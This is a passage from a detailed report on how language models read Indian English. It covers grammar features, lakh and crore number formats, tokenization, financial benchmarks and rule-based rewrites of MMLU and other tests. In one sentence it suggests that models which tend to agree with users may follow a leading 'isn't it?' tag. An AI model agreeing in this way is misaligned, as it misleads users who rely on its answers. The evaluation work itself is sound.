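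Stringer's counts allow a rough estimate of how thinly one feature is spread. The spoken part of ICE-India, about 600,000 words, has 1,439 direct questions in the standard order, and in his smaller sample 29 direct questions kept the order of a statement for every 67 that did not. If that ratio held throughout, the spoken part would contain about 620 questions like "What you are doing?":

1,439 × 29/67 ≈ 620

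That is about one per thousand words of speech, so about one in twenty fifty-word messages would contain an example. The smaller sample covered only certain question words and pronouns, and the true rate could be quite different. At roughly this rate, a few hundred real messages would contain only a handful of examples of any one such feature, too few to measure its effect on a model with any confidence.

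Software can speed up the search for Indian English features. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed that a detector can learn many of these features from a few pairs of sentences about as well as from thousands of labeled examples. They also used it to estimate how densely the features occur in a text. A developer could use such a detector to sort test items by feature density and check whether a model's accuracy falls as density rises.

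### Recognizing words, understanding meaning, grasping intent

In 1985, Larry Smith, who founded the journal *World Englishes* with Kachru, and Cecil Nelson distinguished three levels at which a reader can fail to understand a message. *Intelligibility* is recognizing the words, *comprehensibility* is knowing what they mean, and *interpretability* is grasping what the speaker intends by them.

In an invented example, a landlord posts the notice "Water will come in the mornings only. Kindly adjust." An American tenant recognizes every word, so the notice is intelligible. But comprehensibility fails if the tenant takes *adjust* to mean changing a setting, perhaps on the water heater, when in India it commonly means putting up with something. Even a tenant who knows the Indian meaning may write back to ask when the landlord will fix the supply, without realizing that "kindly adjust" was meant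 to close the subject.

Smith and Nelson were thinking largely of listeners, for whom recognizing words in an unfamiliar accent can be the hard part. Recognition is mostly easy for a model that reads typed text, since the words are already spelled out, so most of the difficulty should lie in meaning and intent. Intent is harder to test than meaning because the answer key has to state what the writer wanted, and Indian readers may disagree about it. Joshi and colleagues cite research showing that even small talk differs among Inner Circle varieties, and they judge that language technology does not yet account sufficiently for such differences.

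Smith and Nelson also held that listeners understand a variety better the more they have heard of it, and that this familiarity matters more than whether they are native speakers. A language model's exposure to a variety comes from its training data. In the dialogue that Ugwuanyi published, Maria Kuteeva notes that this data relies on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which overrepresent people in rich Western countries. If familiarity helps models as it helps people, they should best handle the kinds of Indian English that appear most often online.

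### Five predictions

A small calculation links frequency to the variety gap. Let *k* be the number of Indian English features in an item and *h* the chance that any one of them makes the model miss an item it would have answered correctly in SAE. If the features act independently and the model would get every item right in SAE, then

variety gap = 100 × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*]

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 5 percent. The gap is 5 points if every item contains one feature, about 18.5 points if every item contains four, and half a point if only one item in ten contains a feature. So the gap can vary widely between kinds of text even when the model handles each feature equally well. In practice *h* also differs a lot between features. It should be close to zero for "What you are doing?" and much higher for *only*.

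Each prediction below is an inference from the named sources, none of which mentions it.

**The first prediction is that the gap is small in edited prose and larger in informal text.** It follows from Balasubramanian's findings on register and from Schneider's distinction between public, written norms and private speech, where some changes affect only one of the two. In the formula, edited prose has a low *k*. A paired test with enough items to rule out chance would refute the prediction if a model lost as many points on Indian newspaper reports as on Indian chat messages. The prediction would also fail if a strong model showed no gap on either. That is possible because the informal text that models train on includes plenty from India.

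**The second prediction is that the gap grows with distance from SAE.** This is an inference from Smith and Nelson's work on familiarity, since text further from SAE is usually rarer in the training data. Joshi and colleagues report a parallel in Arabic, where the closeness of the training dialect to the test dialect affected model performance. One could test the prediction by sorting items into bands by feature density and comparing the gap in each. If the gap were the same in lightly and heavily marked text, the prediction would be wrong.

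However, a usage can be far from SAE and still very common online, in which case an account based on familiarity would predict no difficulty and one based on distance would predict some. Test items also have to come from real usage. When Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to put the abstract of an academic paper into Nigerian English, it exaggerated the local features so much that the result no longer read as academic writing, and Mair got a good deal of Nigerian Pidgin from similar requests. A test built from such rewrites could show a large performance gap that few actual users would encounter.

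**Prediction 3: vocabulary and intent cause more trouble than grammar.** Smith's three levels imply this if we set recognition aside, because most grammatical features leave the meaning and intent clear. Schneider's phases also suggest it, because speakers borrow words early, and some of these remain unclear to outsiders. Conventions for asking or refusing can also persist even after a community has given up its original language. Some grammatical features, such as *only* and certain progressives, change the meaning, so the prediction is about the average feature.

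The right test uses four versions of each item. If the original is "Reply by Friday if you know the answer", the vocabulary version is "Revert by Friday if you know the answer", the grammar version is "Reply by Friday if you are knowing the answer", and the fourth version has both changes. If the grammar version lowered the model's score as much as the vocabulary version, or more, the prediction about vocabulary would be wrong. Testing intent requires separate items that ask what the writer wants, like the landlord's notice. If a model did as well on those as on the grammar items, the prediction about intent would be wrong.

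If the prediction holds, a benchmark that someone has rewritten using eWAVE's grammatical features alone will understate the difficulty of real messages.

**Prediction 4. Models will read amounts in *lakh* and *crore* less accurately than the same amounts in millions, even in formal writing.** Kachru's claim that India provides its own norms is easiest to defend for numbers, since a careful Indian editor expects *lakh* and *crore* in a budget or a court filing. The prediction fails if a model reads both forms equally accurately in formal Indian documents.

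Models may make mistakes with Indian number words such as crore, but the sources support different predictions. Official documents and newspapers use these words constantly, so the words must be among the most familiar Indian terms in any large body of training text. Smith and Nelson's argument about familiarity would therefore suggest few mistakes. But converting between the Indian and international number systems also takes arithmetic, and a model that knows what a crore is can still misplace a zero.

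**Prediction 5 is that results vary widely among speakers.** This is an inference from Bhatt's work on class, Sharma's on proficiency, and Leuckert and colleagues' on regional diversity. An average hides this variation. If nine writers have no gap and a tenth has a gap of 30 points, the average gap is 3 points. On Bhatt's account, the tenth writer would probably be poorer and have had less access to standard English than the others.

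Testing this prediction would require many items from each of many writers, along with some record of their schooling and first language. The prediction would be wrong if the gap varied between writers no more than chance would produce. A test whose writers all studied at elite universities would not be enough, because it would leave out the people for whom the theory predicts the largest gaps.

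## Lakh, crore and Indian digit grouping

The sum written as ₹123,456,789 in American digit grouping is ₹12,34,56,789 in Indian grouping. Errors with Indian numbers have a measurable size, unlike most misreadings of Indian English. A model that misunderstands *only* gives a slightly wrong account of a train journey, but one that mistakes a crore for a lakh is wrong by a factor of 100.

### How the system works

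American English names a new unit at every third power of ten: thousand (10^3), million (10^6), billion (10^9). The Indian system also has the thousand, but then names a new unit at every second power: lakh (10^5) and crore (10^7). Indian writers place commas to match these units, first after three digits from the right and then after every two. In 12,34,56,789 the groups are 12 crore, 34 lakh, 56 thousand and 789.

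| Group | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 crore | 12 × 10,000,000 | 120,000,000 |
| 34 lakh | 34 × 100,000 | 3,400,000 |
| 56 thousand | 56 × 1,000 | 56,000 |
| 789 | 789 × 1 | 789 |
| Total | | 123,456,789 |

A quicker way to convert digits is to delete the commas and put new ones every three digits from the right. A crore is ten million and a lakh is a tenth of a million, so 45 crore is 450 million and 45 lakh is 4.5 million.

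Larger amounts combine the words:

| Indian English | Indian digits | American English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lakh | 1,00,000 | 100 thousand |
| 10 lakh | 10,00,000 | 1 million |
| 1 crore | 1,00,00,000 | 10 million |
| 100 crore | 1,00,00,00,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 lakh crore | 10,00,00,00,00,000 | 1 trillion |

In "1 lakh crore", *lakh* multiplies *crore*, just as *hundred* multiplies *million* in "a hundred million". Someone who misread the phrase as a request to convert one lakh into crore would answer 0.01 crore, which is ten million times too small.

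Indian publications tend to use lakh and crore for rupees but millions and billions for foreign currency, so a report on a foreign takeover may use both systems in one sentence.

Abbreviations can cause misreadings. A December 2025 headline in the Financial Express put a share sale at "₹25K-cr", which the article spelled out as ₹25,000 crore. This combines the international *K* for thousand with the Indian *cr* for crore, so the amount is 25 × 10^3 × 10^7, or 250 billion rupees. *L* stands for lakh in "₹12L", but elsewhere it usually means liters. On a bank statement, *Cr* means credit, so "50,000 Cr" is a balance of fifty thousand rupees. Abbreviations may also be harder for models in general. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), models tended to do better with full unit names than with short forms such as *kg*, though the test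 did not include *crore*.

"5 lakh" and "5 lakhs" mean the same thing, and "lakhs of people" is a loose expression like "hundreds of thousands of people". Some writers spell "lakh" as *lac*.

The Indian and Western systems write and name numbers below 100,000, such as 56,789, the same way. A test item whose amounts all stay below 100,000 therefore cannot show whether a model understands the Indian system, even if the item is about India. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) adapted GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to India and four other regions by having a model replace the names, places, foods and currencies but leave the numerical values unchanged. Under that procedure, a house that costs $80,000 would become a house that costs 80,000 rupees. That price is unrealistically low for a house in India, and the item still would not test lakh.

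### What can go wrong, and by how much

| Mistake | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crore read as lakh | 12 crore taken as 1.2 million | 100 times too small |
| Lakh read as crore | 12 lakh taken as 120 million | 100 times too large |
| Crore read as million | 12 crore taken as 12 million | 10 times too small |
| Lakh read as million | 12 lakh taken as 12 million | 10 times too large |
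| Commas counted the American way | 1,00,00,000 taken as one billion | 100 times too large |
| Number cut at the commas | 12,34,567 taken as 12, 34 and 567 | No single ratio |
| Right value in the wrong format | 1,234,567 where the key has 12,34,567 | None, but the item may score zero |

Americans can easily misread Indian numbers because they learn that two commas mean millions and three mean billions. One lakh (1,00,000) has two commas and one crore (1,00,00,000) has three, so counting commas makes a lakh look ten times too large and a crore a hundred times too large.

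Many questions never expose these mistakes. Without knowing what a crore is, a model can calculate that revenue grew by 20 percent when it rose from 500 crore to 600 crore, or copy out "600 crore" when asked for the revenue. The value of a crore matters only when the model has to convert an amount or compare it with one in another unit. For example, if a buyer puts down 0.1 crore on a flat that costs 40 lakh, the deposit is 10 lakh, or 25 percent of the price. A model that mistook a crore for a million would calculate 2.5 percent.

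Some commercial evidence suggests that AI products make such mistakes. *The Crore Problem*, published by the public relations site Everything-PR, describes repeated runs in which AI engines answered questions about Indian box-office takings. In 7 percent of runs an engine equated one crore with one million, which would turn a film's ₹1,800 crore into about $21 million instead of $210 million. Confusion between crore and lakh was less common. This is only a lead worth following up, because a count of errors does not show how often the same engines would have gone wrong on the same takings in millions.

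### The Kensho study of number formats

The most direct evidence on Indian commas comes from Kensho, a company that builds AI for finance. In January 2026 Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested whether models calculate less accurately when only the punctuation of the numbers changes. (They also tested digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, which seldom appear in Indian English.)

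The study started with 500 arithmetic problems, 125 each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It dropped 109 whose numbers were so large that every model failed in a first trial, and 55 more that did not fit its six formats consistently. The remaining 336 used numbers of one to eight digits, some of them decimals, and a script rewrote each problem in all six formats. The largest eight-digit number is just under ten crore, so the study does not cover the amounts in thousands of crore that are common in business news.

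The researchers tested four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B, BLOOMZ 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B). They prompted each model to respond only with the answer, which left little room for written reasoning.

To separate the effect of the format from other influences, such as the length of the numbers, Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression. This kind of statistical model works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Each coefficient is a change in the natural logarithm of the odds compared with the American format. For the Indian format the coefficient was −1.342, so

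odds in the Indian format = e^(−1.342) × odds in the American format ≈ 0.26 × odds in the American format

If a model gets 95 percent of the sums right in the American format, its odds of a correct answer are 95/5 = 19. In the Indian format the odds fall to 19 × 0.26, or about 5, which is an accuracy of 5/6, or about 83 percent. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for every format.

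| Format | Example | Coefficient | Where 95% would fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British | 922,436.38 | 0 | 95% |
| Space, period for decimals (Russia) | 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 88% |
| Apostrophe (Switzerland) | 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 84% |
| Indian | 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 83% |
| Space, comma for decimals (France) | 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 82% |
| Period, comma for decimals (much of Europe, Latin America) | 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 67% |

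The loss in percentage points depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. With the same coefficient, a model at 99 percent would fall only to 96, while one at 80 percent would fall to 51. A model that rarely makes arithmetic errors would therefore lose little accuracy from Indian commas, at least in sums of this kind.

The coefficient also averages over easy and hard versions of the task. In the easy version, Reddy and colleagues accepted an answer in any format. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama coped, handling numbers with unfamiliar punctuation about as well as numbers with none, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had low accuracy on every format. So for a user who wants to know what Indian figures add up to, −1.342 probably overstates the problem.

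The harder version required the model to write its answer in the same format as the question. The researchers tested the model on this without help, with a hint that named the decimal marker and the separator, and with two worked examples.

| Condition | Coefficient | Odds compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Any output format accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Same format required | −0.793 | 0.45 |
| Same format required, with a hint | −0.075 | 0.93 |
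| Same format required, with two examples | +1.694 | 5.4 |

The examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60 percent, so the models could already do much of the arithmetic but needed to see the pattern. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the hint made no noticeable difference. But if each of their coefficients is a comparison with the condition that accepted any format, as seems likely, the hint roughly doubled the odds, from 0.45 to 0.93. It may still have done nothing for the Indian format in particular, because Indian and American numbers both use a period for decimals and a comma as the separator, and a hint that names only those two marks does not mention grouping by twos. A person who wants a model to reply in lakh-style digits should probably show it an example.

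With two examples, Gemini's formatting mistakes almost disappeared, and most of its remaining errors were in arithmetic. Llama 3.3 still made many mistakes in the Indian format even with examples, both in arithmetic and in following instructions such as rounding to three decimal places. Among the small models, Qwen3 4B at its best did about as well as the large models, while Olmo 3 never scored above 40 percent.

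### How models split digits

A language model does not receive a number as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, known as tokens, and the model works on those. The Indian comma changes where the cuts fall:

| Model | 922,436.38 | 9,22,436.38 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Olmo 3, BLOOMZ | 922 · , · 436 · . · 38 | 9 · , · 22 · , · 436 · . · 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Every digit and mark on its own | Every digit and mark on its own |

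Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but Reddy and colleagues were able to count the tokens it produces. The sum 922,436.38 + 4,359 took 12 tokens in American format and 14 in Indian format.

The regression also has a separate coefficient of −0.514 for each additional token per digit. For GPT-4o, the 12-digit example sum grows from 9 tokens to 11, which lowers the log odds by about another 0.09. The full odds ratio would then be about 0.24 instead of 0.26.

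Where a tokenizer splits a number matters because a chunk of digits is easier to use if it always stands for the same unit. When a number has no commas, the tokenizers of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS and Llama 3 split it from the left, so 1234567890 becomes 123 · 456 · 789 · 0. The chunk 123 stands for 1.23 billion in that number but for 123 thousand in 123456. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) introduces a tokenizer for Indian languages that splits digits the same way. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1 · 234 · 567, with the splits where American English puts the commas.

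Indian commas also give each group of digits a fixed place value. In 12,34,567, the pair before the last comma is always thousands and the pair before that is always lakh. This regularity should help models as much as American grouping does. Their lower accuracy on Indian numbers more likely comes from rarely having seen sums written that way, though nobody has tested this.

Gemini's weakness is harder to explain. Reddy and colleagues suggest its one-digit tokens as a cause but acknowledge that these cannot fully explain it. However, Qwen3 4B, the best of the small models, also splits numbers into single digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic.

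Tokenizer tests do not settle the matter for Indian numbers either. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of such tests, checks how closely a tokenizer's cuts match groups of three counted from the right. A tokenizer that cut 1234567 the Indian way, as 12 · 34 · 567, would score 0.5 out of 1 because only one of its two cuts matches. But the test scores only unbroken runs of digits. With commas, every run in 12,34,567 has three digits or fewer, so a tokenizer gets full marks for keeping each run whole. One that splits every digit loses marks on both 12,34,567 and 1,234,567.

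### Is the Indian format really so common in training data?

Reddy and colleagues estimated how often each format appears in training data. They sampled 500,000 documents from each of four large text collections, the Pile, RedPajama, OSCAR and FineWeb2, and searched for strings of digits that matched each format. They discarded strings that matched more than one format. Of the rest, 63.33 percent matched the American format and 9.51 percent the Indian. The discarded strings would include comma-grouped numbers below 100,000, such as 4,359, so these percentages are not shares of all numbers.

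The Indian format's 9.51 percent share is surprisingly high, above the 6.61 percent for the format with periods as separators, which is used in much of Europe and Latin America. Lists may account for part of it. The citation [4,12,136] refers to three sources, but it has the same form as the number 4,12,136, or about 4.12 lakh. The researchers noticed similar contamination in the European format, where many matches were IP addresses, but they report no such check for the Indian one. Lists of three-digit numbers could inflate the American count too, so the net effect on the shares is uncertain.

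A simple check would be to count how often the pair of digits between two commas begins with zero. Real amounts often contain such a pair, as in 12,05,000, and lists almost never do. If the digits were evenly spread, about a tenth of the pairs between commas in real amounts would begin with zero, and round sums would raise the share. A share far below a tenth would mean that many of the matches were lists.

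The true share of Indian-format numbers matters for explaining the penalty. If models do worse on formats they have seen less often, the Swiss format, at 2.08 percent, should be much harder than the Indian one, but the two coefficients are nearly equal. That would make more sense if the true Indian share were closer to the Swiss one. However, the French format, at 10.22 percent, had a larger penalty than either, so frequency cannot fully explain the penalties.

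### Tests of the words *lakh* and *crore*

The Kensho sums contain only digits. No published test appears to compare amounts in lakh and crore with the same amounts in millions, all else being equal, so the prediction that models are less accurate with the Indian words remains untested. The closest studies are of other languages.

Chinese poses a similar difficulty because it names units at 10^4 and 10^8, so translating its numbers into English requires regrouping the digits. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, built a Chinese–English test from business data with ten types of number. Llama 3.1 8B made errors in up to 20 percent of cases on types with large units such as *million* and *billion*. *NUMCoT* (2024) tested conversion between digits and words in Chinese and English, and found that models sometimes got the number or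 position of zeros wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help with these conversions.

Those were small or early models. Li and Sproat (2026) reported tests of newer ones in *Last Words* in October. They invented six languages, each with its own way of building number names, so that no model could have seen the names in training. They gave Claude a short list of examples, such as the words for 1 to 30, and asked it to name 500 other numbers up to 999,999. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Kensho tested, got almost no names completely right when it wrote a program to produce them, and did very poorly in three of the six languages when it reasoned without one. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four languages. Li and Sproat traced its errors in the other two to a bug in their own answer key.

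A model that can work out an invented number system from a few dozen examples should handle *lakh* and *crore*, which are defined in any dictionary. The test doesn't show this directly, because it only used numbers below a million, and a crore is ten million. The task was also presented as a puzzle, whereas "12 cr" can appear in the middle of a long contract with nothing to signal that it needs interpreting.

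### Tests on Indian financial documents

Three benchmarks use Indian financial material, where lakh and crore are very common. Models make mistakes on all three, but the results don't show whether those words caused any of the mistakes.

In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. One question asked for the 2022 revenue of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian software company whose report gives the figure in crore. Twelve of the 20 models answered correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Spörer suggests that Western-trained models are unfamiliar with the unit. That may be so, but a model can copy a revenue figure without knowing what a crore is, and the models that failed may instead have picked the wrong one of many similar figures in the report.

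The errors in Spörer's other Indian example don't seem to come from the unit. Only 2 of the 20 models correctly gave the 2023 revenue growth of Bajaj Finance, a lender, and 6 made up a figure. Growth is a ratio, so the crores cancel out. Spörer attributes the errors to tables that use different fiscal years. He also writes that Indian reports produced the most invented answers, but gives no figures by country.

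*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) uses IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 items based on circulars and rules from India's central bank and securities regulator. Of these, 92 require arithmetic on amounts in the text, such as calculating the largest dividend a small bank may pay. Twelve models averaged 67.2 percent on those items, their lowest average among the four task types.

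Much of that shortfall came from the scoring. The scorer matched each answer's text against a reference, then checked whether the two contained the same set of numbers. But the prompt told the models to show their calculations, which adds numbers that the reference lacks. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed 348 of the arithmetic answers marked wrong, it accepted 272. Counting those as correct would put accuracy at about 92 percent, which is probably too high. Pall manually checked 28 of Gemini's verdicts and found three errors, including one where Gemini had accepted 19,000 crore when the answer was 33,000 crore. The same scoring also counted a second human annotator as disagreeing with the reference on 8 of 44 arithmetic items, although all eight answers were equivalent to the reference.

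The scorer might also have marked some wrong answers as correct. If it ignores units when comparing numbers, it would accept "19,000 lakh" for "19,000 crore", which is too small by a factor of 100.

*Introducing IndFin-Bench*, from CompoundingAI, a firm that sells research tools for the Indian market, describes a test of 100 questions on Indian companies' filings. The best of three models, GPT-5.4, answered 57 correctly. The models had to answer without being given the filings, so the test measures whether they remember or can find a company's figures. A model that always interprets *crore* correctly could still fail it.

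Isolating the effect of the number words would require testing passages from real filings in four versions, with the same amount written as 45 crore, 450 million, 45,00,00,000 and 450,000,000. The questions would have to depend on the value, such as whether the amount exceeds a limit stated in lakh. The scorer would judge the value and the format separately and record the ratio of each wrong value to the correct one. Answers ten times too small on the crore version alone would mean that the model had read *crore* as *million*, and answers a hundred times too small would mean that it had read *crore* as *lakh*.

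## Standard benchmarks rewritten in Indian English

The easiest way to build a paired test is to rewrite the questions of an existing benchmark in Indian English and keep its answer key. But a question can lose its meaning in the rewriting, and a wrong answer caused by a bad rewrite looks the same in the score as one caused by the model misreading the question.

The models in these tests date from 2018 to early 2025, and none of them is current.

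### Rewriting by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), the best-known tool for rewriting benchmarks in Indian English, converts Standard American English text into any of 50 varieties of English. It has rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE). These include 90 features of Indian English, nine-tenths of those the atlas records for the variety.

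The program first parses the sentence, labeling each word with its part of speech and grammatical role. It then checks, for each rule in turn, whether the sentence has the structure the rule needs. A rule that drops *the*, for instance, needs a noun with *the* in front of it. If the structure is there, the program applies the rule with a probability that depends on the eWAVE mark: 100 percent for A, 60 percent for B, 30 percent for C, and zero if the feature is absent or the atlas has no information. The answer key stays the same because the rules are supposed to change the grammar but not the meaning.

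Take the invented question "Who lives in the house near the river?", with "the ferryman" as the answer in the key. Three of the rules would work on it like this:

| Rule | eWAVE mark | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the question word | A | 100% | Who-who lives in the house near the river? |
| Drop *the* | A | 100% | Who-who lives in house near river? |
| Drop third-person *-s* | C | 30% | Who-who live in house near river? |

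The program would stop at the second line seven times out of ten and go on to the third the other three times. It would also try the other 87 rules. Even these three changes create a mismatch between the question and the answer key, because *who-who* implies a list of people and the key still names one ferryman. A reader who knows Indian English well might search the passage for a second person.

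### The first results

Ziems and colleagues tested the rewritten questions on models trained on SAE examples of each task. CoQA contains conversations about short passages, in which later questions depend on earlier ones ("Where did she go?" and then "Why?"). Its F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100. In Spider, a model turns a question into an SQL database query, and "exact match" is the percentage of queries that agree with the reference.

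For CoQA there are two Indian English versions. One came straight from the program, and Indian speakers corrected the other.

| Test | Model | SAE | Indian English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, checked by speakers | BERT | 77.2 | 72.3 | 4.9 |
| CoQA, checked by speakers | RoBERTa | 81.8 | 77.7 | 4.1 |
| CoQA, unchecked | BERT | 77.2 | 70.8 | 6.4 |
| CoQA, unchecked | RoBERTa | 81.8 | 76.1 | 5.7 |
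| Spider, unchecked | BART-large | 67.9 | 61.2 | 6.7 |
| Spider, unchecked | T5-3b | 71.7 | 62.9 | 8.8 |

The gaps here are in points because Ziems and colleagues report percentages that are not comparable between tasks. They divide BERT's loss on the checked questions by its Indian English score, which gives 6.7 percent, but divide T5-3b's loss by its SAE score, which gives 12.3 percent.

The losses were even larger on translation. On a standard 100-point scale, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 42.6 when translating Standard American English into German, but 29.4 when the source text was rewritten in Indian English.

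Ziems and colleagues also read through 30 errors for each variety, some of them surprisingly crude. When the rules removed a *did* or an *is*, a model might answer a yes/no question with a noun phrase, and one bad answer could lead to mistakes in the rest of the conversation. A current chatbot is unlikely to fail in that way, because it has seen vastly more informal English than BERT did. These results are dated and are now mainly useful for showing how the method behaves.

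### Do Indians write like this?

The program changed 6,825 of the 7,983 CoQA questions (85 percent) when it rewrote them in Indian English. Indian English speakers accepted 66.1 percent of the transformations. The acceptance rate was 82.7 percent for Chicano English, the variety spoken by many Mexican Americans.

Speakers accepted the individual rules much more often than the whole questions. Most of the rules behind the Indian English questions scored above 99 percent. If each change had a 99 percent chance of being accepted, independently of the others, a question would need about 41 changes before its chance of being accepted whole fell to 66 percent (0.99^41 ≈ 0.66). CoQA questions are only a few words long, too short for that many changes. Either the changes clash when several occur in one short question, or the two figures measure different things, since a rule's score comes from a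 majority vote, which hides single objections. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the density of features, which fits the first explanation.

After the speakers had fixed or removed the errors, 5,289 questions still differed from SAE, or 66 percent of the set. This probably explains most of the drop in the gap. Suppose that the remaining questions went back into the test in SAE, as seems likely, and that all of the loss came from changed questions. Then BERT's loss per changed question was

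unchecked: 6.4 / 0.855 ≈ 7.5 points

checked: 4.9 / 0.663 ≈ 7.4 points

RoBERTa's figures are 6.7 and 6.2. The corrections left fewer questions in Indian English, but the ones that remained were hardly any easier.

The checkers were eleven speakers of Indian English from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each had to pass a survey by judging sentences in line with the published literature on the variety. The survey keeps out people who only pretend to speak Indian English, but it also favors people who accept the textbook features, and Stringer's counts of word order in questions show that the textbooks can be wrong about how Indians use English.

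A rule-based rewrite can overstate the gap between varieties because Multi-VALUE treats every feature rated A in eWAVE as obligatory, although A means "pervasive or obligatory". For Indian English, it always applies statement order in direct questions ("What they will give?"), but the educated speakers in Stringer's sample used that order in only about 30 percent of such questions. A benchmark rewritten this way has more than three times as many of these questions as the speech it imitates, and it also overuses features that affect articles, progressives and plurals. The result can be hard for anyone to read. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, prints Multi-VALUE's version of a grade-school problem about a boy who buys soda, which ends with "How many ounce sodas buy?", a sentence that few Indians who could pose the problem in English would write.

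The same rewrite can understate the gap because its rules cover only grammar. Ziems and colleagues left out vocabulary because, they argued, no systematic rules describe it well. The rewritten questions therefore cannot test the third prediction in the World Englishes section, that models have more trouble with vocabulary and intent than with grammar.

These two errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Ziems and colleagues regard their unchecked scores as a lower bound on how well a model would handle the real variety, which is plausible for Indian grammar. Evidence from African American English points the other way. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, 2025) tested GPT, Claude, Llama and other models on reasoning problems in that variety and found that almost all of them became unreliable.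 Human-written versions of the problems lowered scores more than Multi-VALUE versions did.

### MMLU in Indian English

The most useful repeat of the experiment rewrites MMLU itself in Indian English. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions in MMLU, BoolQ (yes/no questions that people had typed into Google) and SciQ (school science), leaving the answer options in SAE. The tool could process 11,672 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and it changed all but 118 of those. They tested three models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

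| Benchmark | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| SciQ | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | −0.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The numbers are variety gaps in points, so Gemma did slightly better on MMLU in Indian English. The rewriting changed nearly every question, usually in several places, but no gap is larger than 4.2 points.

Pan and colleagues prefer to take only the questions a model answered correctly in SAE and measure what share it gets wrong in Indian English. By this measure, the losses on MMLU rise to 18.7 percent for Gemma, 8.8 percent for Mistral and 9.2 percent for GPT-4o mini. They reason that a model that can answer a question in one variety should be able to answer it in another, and that little can be learned from questions it never understood.

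The trouble is that this measure counts every reversal in one direction and none in the other. The quantities *b* and *c* from the first section make this visible. GPT-4o mini answered 8,256 of the 11,554 changed MMLU questions correctly in SAE and lost 9.2 percent of those, so *b* is about 760. Its accuracy in Indian English was 68.8 percent, or about 7,950 correct answers, so it must have gained about 450 questions that it had missed in SAE. That is *c*:

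variety gap = 100 × (760 − 450) / 11,554 ≈ 2.7 points

For Gemma, *b* is about 735 and *c* about 810. A model that scores 34 percent on a four-option test is guessing much of the time, and any rewording changes which guesses are right. This accounts for most of Gemma's 18.7 percent.

GPT-4o mini's answer changed between right and wrong on about one question in ten, which is a concern for users even though the net gap is small. It is unclear how much of this is due to Indian English, because rewording the questions in SAE would also have changed some answers. The obvious remedy is to add an SAE paraphrase of each question and subtract the reversals it causes.

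Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time. This gives rough values for *h*, the chance that a single feature costs the model an answer. Eight features that Multi-VALUE always applies to Indian English lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount:

| Feature | Example (SAE → rewritten) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant tag | → You are ill, isn't it? | 2.25 |
| Fronted phrase | I drive to town every Saturday → To town every Saturday I drive | 1.77 |
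| *The* for *a* | a toothache → the toothache | 0.61 |
| Statement order, yes/no question | Do you get the point? → You get the point? | 0.48 |
| Missing *a* | a better grade → better grade | 0.33 |
| Extra progressive | I like → I am liking | 0.33 |
| Plural of mass noun | furniture → furnitures | 0.29 |
| Statement order, *wh-* question | When is she coming? → When she coming? | 0.27 |

Most of these results are what a linguist would expect. Missing articles, odd progressives and statement word order in questions look wrong to an American editor but barely lower the models' scores. Dropping *the* rarely did any harm. The average loss over the eight features is 0.8 points. For a question with four such features, the formula from the section on World Englishes gives a gap of about 3 points, close to what the models lost on BoolQ.

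The tag's effect is surprising, since adding "isn't it?" to the end of a sentence should be harmless. One possible reason is that a tag invites agreement. "The earth is flat, isn't it?" suggests a yes more strongly than "Is the earth flat?", and a model that tends to agree with users may follow the suggestion. If so, the rule that adds the tag also turns a neutral question into a leading one.

The formula assumes that features act independently, but the evidence here is against it. On 4,452 questions to which three Singapore English rules all applied, the separate losses added up to 1.21 points, but applying the three rules together reduced scores by 2.00 points. On the subset that models had answered correctly in SAE, one pair of rules caused a smaller loss together than the sum of their separate losses. Losses per feature can therefore help identify which features matter, but they are a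 poor basis for predicting the total loss.

### Letting a model do the rewriting

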